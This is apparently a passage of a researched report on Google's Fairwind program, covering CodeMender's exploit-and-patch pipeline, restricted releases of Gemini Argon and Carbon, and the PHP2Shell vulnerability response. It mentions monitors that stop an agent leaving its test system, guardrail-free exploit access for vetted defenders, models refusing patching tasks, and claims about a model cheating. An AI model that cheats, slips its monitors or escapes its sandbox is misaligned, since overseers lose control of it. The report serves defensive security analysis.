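**Verify.** The flaw is still only a suspicion, because the comparison might happen in another file that the model never read. To check, CodeMender builds the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the customer controls, then writes an exploit and runs it against the program. The exploit might log in as one invented patient and request another's appointment. If the program returns it, the flaw is real.

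This stage would be the most useful to a thief, but it also saves developers from chasing false alarms, which Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* calls the most critical bottleneck in securing applications.

**Fix.** CodeMender then looks for the root cause, which may not be where the damage appears. In one case that Popa and Flynn described in 2025, a crash report pointed to a heap buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The actual mistake was in how the program tracked elements while reading XML, a common format for structured text. A patch at the point of the crash could have left that mistake in place.

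After writing a patch, CodeMender tests it and has a language model judge compare the new code with the original. A patch could make a booking program secure but useless by stopping it from showing appointments, so the judge looks for unintended changes in behavior. If it finds one, CodeMender revises the patch. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) compares these checking agents to peer reviewers. The comparison is a little generous, because a language model reviewer may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the patch.

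The developer sees the proposed patch as a diff, which shows the lines that would change, and accepts or rejects it. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) states that developers review and approve patches by hand before any code enters the repository, the shared store of a project's code. Customers can run CodeMender unattended as part of an automated process, but it still cannot commit a patch without approval.

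People also choose earlier what to scan and which confirmed flaws to fix first, but approval is the decision that can stop a bad patch. Google calls the system autonomous, and it largely is until a developer has to approve the patch. When Flynn writes of patches in minutes, he is presumably counting the time until a patch is ready for the developer, not the time she needs to understand it. If CodeMender gives her 60 patches at once, she can delay the rest while she reads each one properly, or she can start approving them on trust.

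### What Google gets to see

To use CodeMender, an organization has to show Google some of the weakest parts of its systems. *Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* (2026), a September column in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, objects that governments are in practice handing Big Tech the keys to state infrastructure because they have no alternative.

Under Google's data rules, the client sends the files or snippets that the agent needs rather than the customer's whole repository, along with details of the flaws, proposed patches and the results of commands. All building, testing and simulated attacks run on machines the customer manages. Google Cloud keeps session data, including code snippets, for up to seven days so that users can resume an interrupted scan, and customers can delete it sooner. Google Cloud says that none of its engineers can read this data and that it never trains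 its models on customers' code.

Gerstenhaber and Viernickel had promised "zero retention of source code data" in July, which is hard to reconcile with storing snippets for seven days. The documentation is more specific and probably the better guide. KIberblick reports that Google offers Fairwind partners zero data retention if they use the model directly, without CodeMender. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that the platform keeps some customer data for limited periods by default.

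This privacy makes misuse harder for Google to detect. If nobody at Google can read a partner's sessions, the company must rely on automated checks and the partner's own records to learn that one of the partner's employees has been attacking someone else's systems. A ministry would probably accept that tradeoff, and Google might too, but it makes the background check more important.

The larger worry in the Polish column seems to be dependence on Google, which deleting the data does not reduce. A government that builds its defenses around Flash Cyber needs Google to keep supplying it. Google is an American company, and nothing in Fairwind's terms could protect a partner in Warsaw from an order like the one that cut off vetted defenders' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June.

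### The scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

Google published several results for the program's first model. Most came from Google itself or from parts of the company.

| Test | What it measures | Flash Cyber | Compared with | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding real vulnerabilities in C and C++ code | 86.2% | Claude Mythos 5, 83.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol, 83.6% | Google, for its own model |
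| Google's internal test | Finding vulnerabilities in code in 20 programming languages | Over 70% | Earlier Google models, which scored lower | Google |
| CWE-Bench | Patching vulnerabilities, one attempt each | 47.2% | An unnamed leading model, 47.8% | Collinear, an outside evaluator |
| Chrome patches | Correct patches for flaws in the browser | 2.6 times more | The best commercial models, unnamed | Google's Chrome security team |
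| Penetration testing | Recall, the share of the flaws present that a model finds | 7.5–9.7% higher | Other leading models, at 2.3–5.2 times the cost | Wiz, owned by Google |

In the CyberGym scores that SiliconANGLE reported, a small, cheap model leads two much more famous ones by 2.4 points. Differences in how the companies ran the test could easily account for that lead. When Google published CyberGym results for the previous cyber model in July, it took competitors' scores from their own reports and let CodeMender call its model up to five times for each final answer. If it did the same in September, the scores compare whole set-ups, not just models. That may be the more useful comparison for a partner who will use the model through CodeMender anyway.

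CyberGym covers only C and C++, so a model's score on it would be little guide to how well the model handles a booking program written in PHP or Python. Google's own test was meant to fill that gap, but outsiders can't inspect it, and Google didn't report any competitor's score.

Collinear's result is the most useful, because an outsider ran the test and it concerns patching. Flash Cyber fixed 47% of the flaws at the first attempt. Google reasonably presents this as good value, since the leading model did only slightly better and cost significantly more. Partners may do better than 47%, because CodeMender can test a patch and try again. Still, Flynn's promise of verified patches in minutes must apply only to the flaws the model can fix.

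The Chrome figure is hard to judge without the underlying counts, because the team could have compared ten patches or a thousand. Guardrails may also have affected it. In July, Google left Anthropic's newer models out of a different Chrome test because they refused the work. If competing models also refused some of the patching tasks in September, the gap would partly reflect their guardrails. Defenders might not care why a model failed, though, since a refusal still leaves the flaw unpatched.

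Google also reports that its cloud vulnerability researchers used Flash Cyber to find a critical flaw in under two hours, and that such a discovery usually takes months. This is a single success, and Google does not report how many searches found nothing.

Google says it concentrated on fixing flaws and gave exploitation a lower priority. The launch results include no score for writing exploits, so they don't show how much difference this made. Popa and Flynn reported in July that the previous model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, had found a memory flaw in a sensitive Google service and then produced a completely reliable exploit that got around two standard protections. Nothing suggests that its successor lost this ability. The published safety assessment, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), doesn't help much here because it covers the ordinary version. It concludes that the ordinary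 version is unlikely to reach any of the capability levels that call for special attention under the company's safety framework.

### Small hospitals, utilities and volunteers

A small hospital would struggle to meet Fairwind's terms because it may have only two IT staff and no internal incident response team. It may rely on an outside contractor, and the published rules don't make clear whether a contractor could use the model on its behalf. A local water utility could have the same trouble. Someone who maintains popular open-source software in their spare time might have no organization for Google to investigate.

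Offering access through Google Cloud favors existing customers, who already have a contact there, and large customers presumably get faster responses. Google also has an interest in using its best defensive model to attract new customers. By contrast, OpenAI's Trusted Access lets individual defenders verify themselves, and Anthropic included the Linux Foundation among the first members of Project Glasswing.

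Exclusion probably matters less for the hospital than it seems. Like the clinics, it buys most of its software and can't patch it, so it gains more if the supplier is a partner than if it were one itself. Volunteer maintainers, by contrast, can patch their code, and thousands of companies may have copied that code into their own products, so excluding them keeps out the people best placed to fix the flaw for everyone. Google lists software maintainers among those with prioritized access to Flash Cyber, but it hasn't explained how an unpaid volunteer would satisfy terms written for organizations with employees and security teams.

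Google's main reply is that any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with publicly available models. The default is the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash, which launched at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, so cost need not keep small projects out. According to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*, the agent can also run on a customer's own premises or in other companies' clouds, although setting it up still requires a Google Cloud project.

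The public version may be nearly as good at finding flaws, since the previous restricted model had only a modest lead over the ordinary one in Google's V8 test. Verifying flaws is a bigger problem. Google Cloud recommends a cyber model for that stage and warns in its documentation that the guardrails on its newer public models, such as Argon, may block requests to write exploits or confirm flaws. When a request is blocked, CodeMender tries again with Flash Cyber if the customer has access to it, and with the ordinary 3.8 Flash if not. People outside Fairwind therefore get weaker help separating real flaws from false alarms, and volunteers with two free evenings a week have little time to do that by hand.

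Google's second reply, from Flynn, is that the company's charitable arm, Google.org, has given $36 million to 35 cyber clinics in the United States, which provide free, hands-on security help to more than 1,250 hospitals, public school districts and local utilities. That is roughly $1 million per clinic, or at most about $29,000 for each organization helped. For a small hospital, a person who can set up secure logins and install overdue patches may well be more useful than access to Flash Cyber. But the $36 million is funding to date, not new money to make up for exclusion from Fairwind, and it does little for volunteer maintainers or anyone outside the US.

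Google has helped maintainers more directly by sending them finished patches, as it did with the 72 fixes in 2025. Maintainers don't need to apply or pass a background check to receive a patch, but they do need time to review it. However, Google chooses which projects to help, and a maintainer who wants to search the rest of the code has to use the public models. Flynn promises to expand access and to consult open-weight community leaders on balancing openness and security, but gives no timetable.

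## 30 September to 13 October 2026: Gemini 4 Argon sets the pattern

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, the first frontier model in Fairwind, on 30 September 2026, when the program was four weeks old. Until then, partners had used Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a small, specialized model. Argon was a general model that beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on most of the tests Google published. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reports that outside Google only Fairwind members could use it at first. Those members included Palo Alto Networks, one of the companies that had praised CodeMender in July.

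In the announcement, Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing and still strengthening Argon's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons development. Google DeepMind's page on Fairwind gives another reason, which is to give defenders a "critical head start against cyber threats". These reasons imply delays of very different lengths. The government's review can take up to 30 days and safeguards take as long as the engineers need, but patching widely used software can take months, as was clear from flaws in the programming language PHP that autumn.

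Google waited 13 days before opening Argon to everyone else on 13 October, through its developer interface, its AI Studio tool and the Gemini app. KIberblick gives the introductory price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, both due to double after 30 November. Google began the same sequence with Carbon about two weeks later.

Argon's lead over its rivals was modest. On DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, it scored 77.9%, against 74.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The larger change was in its output limit, which rose to 1 million tokens from 64,000 in earlier Gemini models. That should suit jobs such as tracing a fault through a large program.

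### What "guardrail-free" access meant

Riley reports that Fairwind members and Google's own teams got a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails. A partner's tester could ask for a working exploit without being blocked by the filters for cyber misuse. The guardrails against other harms, such as help with weapons, presumably stayed, so "Guardrail-Free" is slightly too strong in the title *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026).

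Google also built separate monitors that check Argon's written reasoning and actions and can stop the model if it goes beyond what the user intended. They are useful if an agent leaves the system it is supposed to be testing, but they offer much less protection against a dishonest employee, because that user intends the attack. Google relies on Fairwind's background checks and login rules to address that risk.

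Defenders wanted the guardrails removed mainly so they could prove that a suspected flaw was real, as the booking company's tester had to do before her managers would act. In 2024, PHP's maintainers were similarly reluctant to act without proof, and far more was at stake.

### Early finds, including a flaw in hospital software

According to Kovacs, Google said at the launch that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. Hospitals are among the organizations Fairwind is supposed to protect, so the finding would reflect well on the program. But this is Google's own claim, and it covers only the discovery. It matters more to hospitals whether the software's maker confirmed the flaw, whether a patch exists and whether anyone has installed it. Google had good reason to withhold the details if hospitals were still exposed. Without those details, the claim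 is some evidence that Argon can find serious flaws, but it doesn't show that any hospital became safer.

Google's engineers used Argon defensively by having it translate C and C++ code into Rust, a language designed to prevent most memory errors, which are mistakes in how a program stores and reuses data. Riley reports that the largest project was the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, Zircon, which has more than 800,000 lines. In libgav1, a video decoder that already had a Rust version, Argon's agents rewrote 32,000 lines of speed-critical code, and the result ran 2.7 times faster with no change to the video. If such translations are reliable, they remove many flaws without anyone having to find them first, but few outside organizations could have finished such a project within 13 days.

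### PHP2Shell, from an old bug to a patch

Google and others estimate that PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites, including Wikipedia and every site built with WordPress. PHP2Shell is a pair of critical vulnerabilities in PHP itself, both memory errors. Wiz's *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could use them to run code on a server without logging in, even if the website's own code was secure. If the booking company had written its program in PHP, it could have added the missing check for all 400 clinics and still been open to attack.

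| Date | Event | Days from Wiz's find |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A user reports what looks like a harmless bug | |
| 2024 | An outside audit finds the problem again, and PHP's maintainers leave it unfixed | |
| 1 August 2026 | The security firm Calif finds a way to exploit it | 18 before |
| 11 August | Calif reports it to PHP | 8 before |
| 19 August | Wiz finds the flaws independently | 0 |
| Early September | Google launches Fairwind | About 14 after |
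| 13 October | General release of Argon | 55 after |
| 17 October | First reported attempt at an attack, though some dispute it | 59 after |
| 20 October | Details leak | 62 after |
| 21 October | PHP releases patches | 63 after |
| 19 November | PHP patches seven more critical flaws, one of which gets around the October fix | 92 after |

The 2024 audit was the first missed chance to fix the bug. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair. Each option risked breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to crash them, or forcing changes to many add-ons maintained by other people. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the bug to run code, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work. The repair stalled and restarted for months.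 The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language's development, called this a structural failure (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

Calif began looking at PHP through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative that funds security audits of open-source software. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* says the firm did not expect to find anything critical, because other teams and AI labs had already run extensive AI-assisted audits of PHP. But Calif's Stefan Esser had found a related flaw in 2004, and by asking questions based on that work, the firm's researchers found a route to an exploit within a few days. They kept looking until they found more reliable routes.

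After the maintainers received Calif's report, everyone at the foundation who worked on security made the fix their top priority. The bug was no more dangerous than it had been in 2024, but the maintainers now had proof of the danger. The practical case for letting defenders build exploits is that an exploit provides this proof.

### OpenAI's part, and whether the case supports Fairwind

KIberblick correctly cites Wiz's discovery on 19 August as an example of a defender using Argon before the public could. It doesn't mention that Calif had found the first flaw 18 days earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or that Wiz, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), used Sol and its own Wiz Atlas alongside Argon. Since Wiz combined all three, its success can't show how much Argon added.

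OpenAI also paid for Calif's audit and helped organize the response. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says the company led a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security providers for two months, while PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes. It credits Wiz with independently finding and reporting both flaws. PHP's advisory credits researchers from Calif, Wiz and OpenAI together.

Sol had been generally available since 9 July, more than three weeks before Calif's discovery. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, notes that Patch the Planet can give open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cyber models. But Calif says it used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. If so, a skilled attacker could have begun a similar search that summer with much the same models. The defenders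 found the flaws first because someone paid an expert team that knew where to look.

This makes PHP2Shell poor evidence for the Fairwind Program. Wiz found the flaws two weeks before the program existed, and it had access to Argon because Google owns Wiz, so it didn't have to apply or pass a background check. The case is somewhat better evidence for early access in general, since Wiz used an unreleased model to find serious flaws and help get them fixed. That evidence is still weak, because another team had already found one of the flaws with a model anyone could buy. Stronger evidence for Fairwind would be an outside partner using Argon or Carbon to find and fix a flaw that people with public models had missed.

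The case offers some evidence of how early access can affect the balance between attackers and defenders. Tzadik and colleagues write that the exploit needed a chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could manage, and that frontier models let the team build and adapt working exploits for several applications in hours. For years, PHP had been protected mostly by the difficulty of exploiting it. A model can remove that difficulty for attackers too, unless guardrails or a restricted release prevent it.

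Greig reports that OpenAI and Trail of Bits, another security company, found the same flaws while auditing PHP. Krazit describes OpenAI's role as verifying Calif's find, so these may not all count as separate discoveries. Wiz's does, however, and two independent discoveries within three weeks suggest that a third might have come soon. The overlap supports the hope that defenders who search first will find what attackers would have found. It also means that attackers might have found the flaws on any day before the patch.

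The risk rose slightly on 13 October, when Google opened Argon to the public. The head start with the model ended eight days before PHP's patches were ready for the best-known flaw Wiz had found with it. The public version had its cyber guardrails on, and there is no sign that an attacker used it on PHP.

### Why protection took so much longer than discovery

Calif found a route to an exploit within days, while PHP's developers took 71 days after the report to release a patch, partly because the repair was awkward. The PHP Foundation says both flaws "sit in parts of PHP that nearly every request touches", so a careless fix could have slowed or broken a large part of the web. Meanwhile, Cloudflare, Akamai, Fastly and other companies that handle traffic for many websites prepared to block attacks on customers who could not patch immediately.

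Preparing so many companies meant telling more people, and rumors appeared on social media on 19 October. Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. The foundation says the video sped up other people's attempts to build exploits. PHP moved its announcement from 22 to 21 October but could not publish immediately because it was still packaging the fix.

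Early on 21 October Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the patch in advance, released it to its own users before PHP did. Anyone could then work out the flaw from the patch, while most PHP users had nothing to install. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) includes a defense of the decision by Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, who points to reports that attacks had already begun. Barnes finds the reports unconvincing and thinks Chainguard was wrong to release the patch early.

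The evidence on early attacks is mixed. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, also dates the first attempts to 17 October. But attempts do not show that anyone broke in, and the foundation found no working exploit among those it saw circulating on the evening of 20 October. Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, releasing early protected Chainguard's users but put everyone else's at some risk.

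PHP released its update at about 14:00 UTC on 21 October, according to The Hacker News. By then the European Union's and Britain's cyber agencies had advised organizations to take systems offline, and companies and governments took down hundreds of websites that day as a first protection. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. An AI model that writes patches in minutes doesn't help much with those tasks, although one that tracks an organization's software might.

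Wiz found in *PHP2Shell* (Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026) that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in the days after the announcement, but the number of organizations with at least one such machine fell by only 47.9%. The gap could mean that many organizations fixed most of their servers but missed a few. A single vulnerable server may be enough for an attacker. Wiz cautions that its figures don't separate patching from other responses, such as retiring a machine or disconnecting it from the internet. Its data also cover organizations it can observe, which may well act faster than a small clinic.

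Many servers had no official patch to install because PHP supports only version 8.2 and later. Greig cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, separately found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or about 15%, reported a version that PHP no longer supports. That share is well below Talos's estimate, but it counts only servers that reveal their version. More time with a frontier model would have helped the unsupported servers only if someone had used it to upgrade them or to write a patch that PHP did not supply.

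Wiz had set up decoy servers to observe attacks, and every PHP2Shell attempt it had captured there by 27 October had failed. Some of the tools used under the PHP2Shell name had nothing to do with the flaws. The failures are better evidence about the tools then in public circulation than about whether the flaws were dangerous, because partners had privately shown Wiz exploits that worked against a variety of targets.

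*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded on 30 October that a wave of mass website hacks had largely been averted. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The lack of mass attacks can't settle that question, because a successful response would also have prevented them. The preparation, the shutdowns and the difficulty of the exploit probably all helped, but there is no way to test what would have happened if one of them had been missing.

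On 19 November PHP released fixes for 17 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, although Tzadik and colleagues had written that the October patch fixed the issue "at its core" and eliminated all variants. Bar (2026), in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities*, another Wiz post, warned that October's stopgap defenses did not cover all the new flaws, though Wiz knew of no attacks exploiting those flaws at that point.

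Several of those involved have since tried to make the next repair go better. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI drew up a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI, with a project's maintainers deciding who learns first. That could limit how many people know about a flaw early, but it would leave some defenders unprepared. The PHP Foundation says a serious flaw with a difficult fix would now reach its leaders much sooner. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), it also asks organizations that depend on PHP to help sustain the security work. More money would address a shortage that model access alone can't, since PHP already knew about the bug in 2024 but lacked people with the time and knowledge to fix it.

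## 28 October 2026: Gemini 4 Carbon goes to selected defenders

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon at 17:00 UTC on Wednesday 28 October 2026, 15 days after opening Argon to paying users. The summary of Kavukcuoglu's post credits it with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". "Long horizon" means that it can keep working on one job for a long time. Google's teams had seen it spend days finding and fixing bugs in large programs.

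Hardly anyone else could try this yet. As KIberblick and Pogorelec describe the plan, Google would open Carbon in three stages:

1. That week, "a subset of cyber defenders" would get it.
2. Google would then gradually add more trusted partners through the Fairwind Program.
3. Developers, businesses and consumers would follow "as soon as possible".

Google gave no date for the third stage. According to KIberblick, it also did not say which regions would get Carbon or whether it would be available in the European Union.

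The start of the first stage is also a little unclear. On the day of the announcement, Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* that Carbon would arrive "later this week". The next afternoon, Constantin wrote that Google had already released it to a small group. If the first defenders didn't get access until Friday 30 October, they had 11 days before the general release instead of 13. Partners who joined in the second stage had even less time, and Google does not appear to have said when that stage began or how many organizations it added.

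On the day Google announced Carbon, the model led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 59 points, so most users could not access the highest-ranked model.

### Who the first users were

Google did not name the first users, and no outside organization seems to have said publicly that it was one of them. Argon's launch a month earlier had been slightly more open, since Palo Alto Networks was known to be among the Fairwind members with access. Anthropic had named eleven outside partners when it launched Project Glasswing in April.

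All the known defensive users of Carbon were parts of Google. Pogorelec reports that the Chrome team had compared Carbon's patches with those of another lab's model, and that Wiz had tested its ability to find weaknesses in websites. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* that, by the day of the general release, Google DeepMind had also used agents built on Carbon to prove security guarantees for libsignal, the code library behind the messaging app Signal. This work is useful, and a safer Chrome protects many people. But Google's own teams would have had Carbon early whatever Google decided about everyone else, so their results are not evidence of what the restricted release achieved.

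At least one outside organization, Artificial Analysis, ran the model. TrustList describes the firm's score as an independent test, so the firm had some kind of access. But it is an evaluator and had no systems to defend with Carbon.

Reports also differ on whether the first users received Carbon through Fairwind. Deutscher wrote that Carbon would become available through the program, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, also wrote that it would go to vetted defenders through Fairwind. Pogorelec and TrustList put Fairwind in the second stage, after the first defenders. Both versions could be right, because Pogorelec writes of "additional" trusted partners, so the first defenders may already have been Fairwind partners. That seems likely, since Fairwind was Google's established way of vetting defenders, but Google could have made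 separate arrangements with a few organizations it knew well.

The figure of more than 650 partners, which several reports repeat, covers Fairwind as a whole, not just the organizations that had Carbon. Google gave it when the program launched in September, before Carbon was announced. A bank that had passed Google's background check in September could not assume that it would get the new model in October.

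Google has not published the number of first users or a breakdown by type. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it favored companies that could pass their fixes on to many users or organizations that would mostly protect their own networks.

### Google's reasons for waiting

Google wanted to get feedback from the first users and keep adjusting Carbon's guardrails before opening the model widely. It also mentioned its part in the US government's voluntary testing. KIberblick calls the rollout deliberately cautious.

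How much the feedback could help with the guardrails depends on which version the defenders had. Argon's first users had worked without its cyber guardrails. If Carbon's did too, a tester at the booking company could tell Google how far the model would go toward a working attack on patient records, which would help Google decide what to block. But Google would need some users with the guardrails on to learn how often the filters stop ordinary programmers from doing harmless work. It is unclear which version Carbon's first users got, or whether Google gave out both.

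The reasons reported from the announcement are mostly about preparing Carbon for wider release, rather than giving defenders time to patch. The promise of access "as soon as possible" suggests that the wait was undesirable and would end when the safeguards were ready. Google may well have also wanted to give defenders time, but on this wording they would get however long the other preparations took.

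The missing date made that time harder to use. If the booking company's tester knows she has two weeks, she starts with the code that guards patient records and leaves the rest, but if she has three months, she can work through the whole program and give the developers time to fix each flaw properly. Without a date, the sensible plan is to assume two weeks. Argon's restricted release had lasted 13 days, and Carbon's turned out to last just as long, but defenders could not be sure of that at the time.

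Google had decent reasons not to set a date. It couldn't know what the first users would find, and a public deadline would have pressured its engineers to release Carbon before its guardrails were ready. But it could have committed to an earliest date, such as 10 November, which would have let defenders plan without forcing Google to release anything that day.

### Did the government organize the restricted release?

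Google ran the restricted release of Carbon and announced both the restriction and its end. Some reports mention the government's testing right alongside the restriction, so a reader could easily think the government had organized the whole thing as a voluntary effort.

The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), credited to "AI-Assisted Editorial Staff", goes furthest in this direction. It says Google limited access "pending guardrail work and voluntary U.S. government testing", which makes the testing sound like a condition for wider release. Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks* mentions further testing but doesn't say who would do it.

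| Source | First users | What it says about testing |
|---|---|---|
| KIberblick | A selection of security teams, with Fairwind widening access later | Google takes part in the government's voluntary testing of new models and cites this in explaining its caution |
| TrustList | A subset of cyber defenders, with Fairwind widening access later | Google is taking part in the government's voluntary process |
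| Free Press Journal | Selected defenders, through Fairwind | "Safeguards undergo further testing" |
| The Culled Criterion | Defenders in Fairwind | Access is limited until guardrail work and government testing are done |

KIberblick and TrustList give more careful accounts. In both, Google says that it takes part in a process for testing models before release. Neither reports Google saying that an agency had tested Carbon, or that the general release depended on the result. KIberblick labels its article as produced with AI assistance and checked by an editor, so its exact wording shouldn't carry too much weight, but TrustList independently gives nearly the same paraphrase.

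The word "voluntary" probably adds to the confusion because it fits both arrangements. Google volunteers for the government's tests and, as far as outsiders can tell, also chose to restrict Carbon, since no law required it to. Calling the whole episode voluntary is therefore half right, but that doesn't mean the government organized it.

It is less clear whether the government influenced the release. Google had a testing agreement with CAISI and had attended the White House's briefing on the framework, but it is not public whether Carbon counted as a covered frontier model, whether any agency tested it, or what any tests found. It is also not known whether officials saw the list of first users, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June, or asked Google to wait.

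If, in line with the June order's wording, the 30-day review ended before trusted partners got Carbon, the agencies could have started on 28 September at the earliest and would have finished before the first outside defenders got the model on or after 28 October. In that case, the testing can't explain why everyone else had to wait until 10 November. If the review instead ran up to the public release, the agencies could have started as early as 11 October and still been testing while the defenders used the model, so the testing could explain some of the wait.

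Google cited the testing as a reason for caution, which fits the second reading better. But it may have been describing its general practice, in which case the remark is not evidence about Carbon's timetable.

The restricted releases of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Argon and Carbon each lasted 13 days, all within five months. That looks like more than chance, and because the government asked for the restriction on GPT-5.6, it may have asked for Google's too. But Google's own calendar explains its two waits about as well. Google announced both Argon and Carbon on a Wednesday and opened both on the Tuesday 13 days later, and companies like to launch products on a regular schedule. Nothing known about the framework sets a period of 13 days.

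OpenAI had also said in June that it was acting at the government's request. Google is not known to have said the same about Carbon. This is some evidence that the government made no such request, but the evidence is weaker because the process was not public. An agency could have tested Carbon for weeks without outsiders knowing.

Most likely, Google decided on the restricted release itself, as it had for Flash Cyber in July and Argon in September, and the government's testing was at most one constraint on the schedule. If it later emerged that officials had asked for the 13-day wait, Google's public explanation would look incomplete, and the wait would be partly a result of government policy.

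### How commentators received it

Readers outside the security field could easily have missed the restriction. *US tech giant Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), an Anadolu Agency wire story published by The Express Tribune, mentions the first place on the index and advances in coding and cybersecurity in its opening summary, but not the limits on access. Kovacs, writing for security professionals, included those limits in his summary.

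Aleksei Aleinikov, a cloud and security engineer, complained that most headlines left out that "almost nobody can use it". Aleinikov (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Review*, found it awkward to review a model that no one outside Google's rollout had run on their own code. All his figures came from Google, Artificial Analysis or other outside leaderboards. KIberblick similarly complained that outsiders had no way to check Google's claims that Carbon cheats less and makes fewer unsupported statements than Argon. The first users could have checked these claims, but readers who didn't know who those users were couldn't ask them.

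TrustList advised buyers to plan on Argon instead of Carbon, and KIberblick advised software teams to plan around a model they could use that day. Aleinikov suggested Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra for people who needed something immediately, but advised defenders in government, healthcare and telecommunications to apply to Fairwind.

The cost figures Aleinikov cites from Artificial Analysis suggest that ordinary customers didn't lose much by waiting. The average task on the index cost $7.76 with Carbon, $10.04 with Opus 5.5 and $6.25 with Astra. A customer without access to Carbon could therefore use Astra, which scored two points lower, for about a fifth less. The loss may have been larger for security work, where Aleinikov thought Carbon's lead was biggest. Attackers could also buy Opus 5.5 and Astra, but only with the models' guardrails on.

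Google had given Carbon the same introductory price as Argon. Andrew O'Shei, a developer who teaches at a university in Paris, took this as a sign that Google wanted customers to run Carbon continuously on large codebases. He may be reading too much into the price, particularly since it is temporary. Continuous use would suit defenders, though, because they need to recheck a program whenever its code changes.

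The Culled Criterion was more concerned with Google's power over access, pointing out that the company publishing Carbon's scores also decides who may use the unrestricted version. The worry is fair even if Google chose its first users well. A company in that position could favor its own cloud customers, or partners unlikely to criticize the model in public, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. There is no evidence that Google did either. Google could make the suspicion easier to dismiss by naming some of the first users or letting an outside body review the selection.

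The article also listed evidence that would change its view of Carbon: outside tests with the guardrails on, a general release, or case studies from Fairwind members that included patching times. The general release came less than two weeks later. The case studies would be the most useful for judging the head start, because the head start is most likely to fail at the patching stage.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*, defended the restriction, or at least thought it followed from Carbon's ability to confirm flaws by exploiting them. In his view, this is why Google withheld general access and had partners test Carbon first. That is probably the best short explanation of why Carbon started with defenders. It explains less well why Google opened access to everyone else 13 days later, since Carbon could presumably still exploit flaws then.

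## What tests showed of Carbon's ability to find, exploit and patch flaws

Carbon's ability to confirm flaws by exploiting them is probably the best reason for having released it to defenders first. Google reported scores for how well Carbon found, exploited and patched flaws. Pogorelec gives the three scores in this table.

| Test | What the model has to do | Carbon | Best score in the benchmark's own paper |
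|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Trigger a known flaw in a browser engine or the Linux kernel | 88.2% | GPT-5.5, 58% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | 54.8% | Claude Mythos Preview, 17.5% |
| CWE-bench | Find and patch flaws in an unfamiliar program | 71.0% | Claude Opus 5.5, 67.1% |

The last column makes Carbon look better than it should on the first two tests, because the SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym papers cover models from the spring of 2026 or earlier. Carbon's leads there include about half a year of industry-wide progress. The CWE-bench comparison is with a model Carbon was competing against in October.

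Google says Carbon leads current rivals on all three tests, according to Constantin. ClawBeat's *Google’s Gemini 4 Carbon tops the charts (for now)* (2026), a summary of an article in the newsletter The Rundown, puts Carbon 12 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus in "hacking" without naming the test. I would not rely heavily on this secondhand figure, but a 12-point lead would be about three times Carbon's lead in patching.

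### SEC-bench Pro: finding flaws

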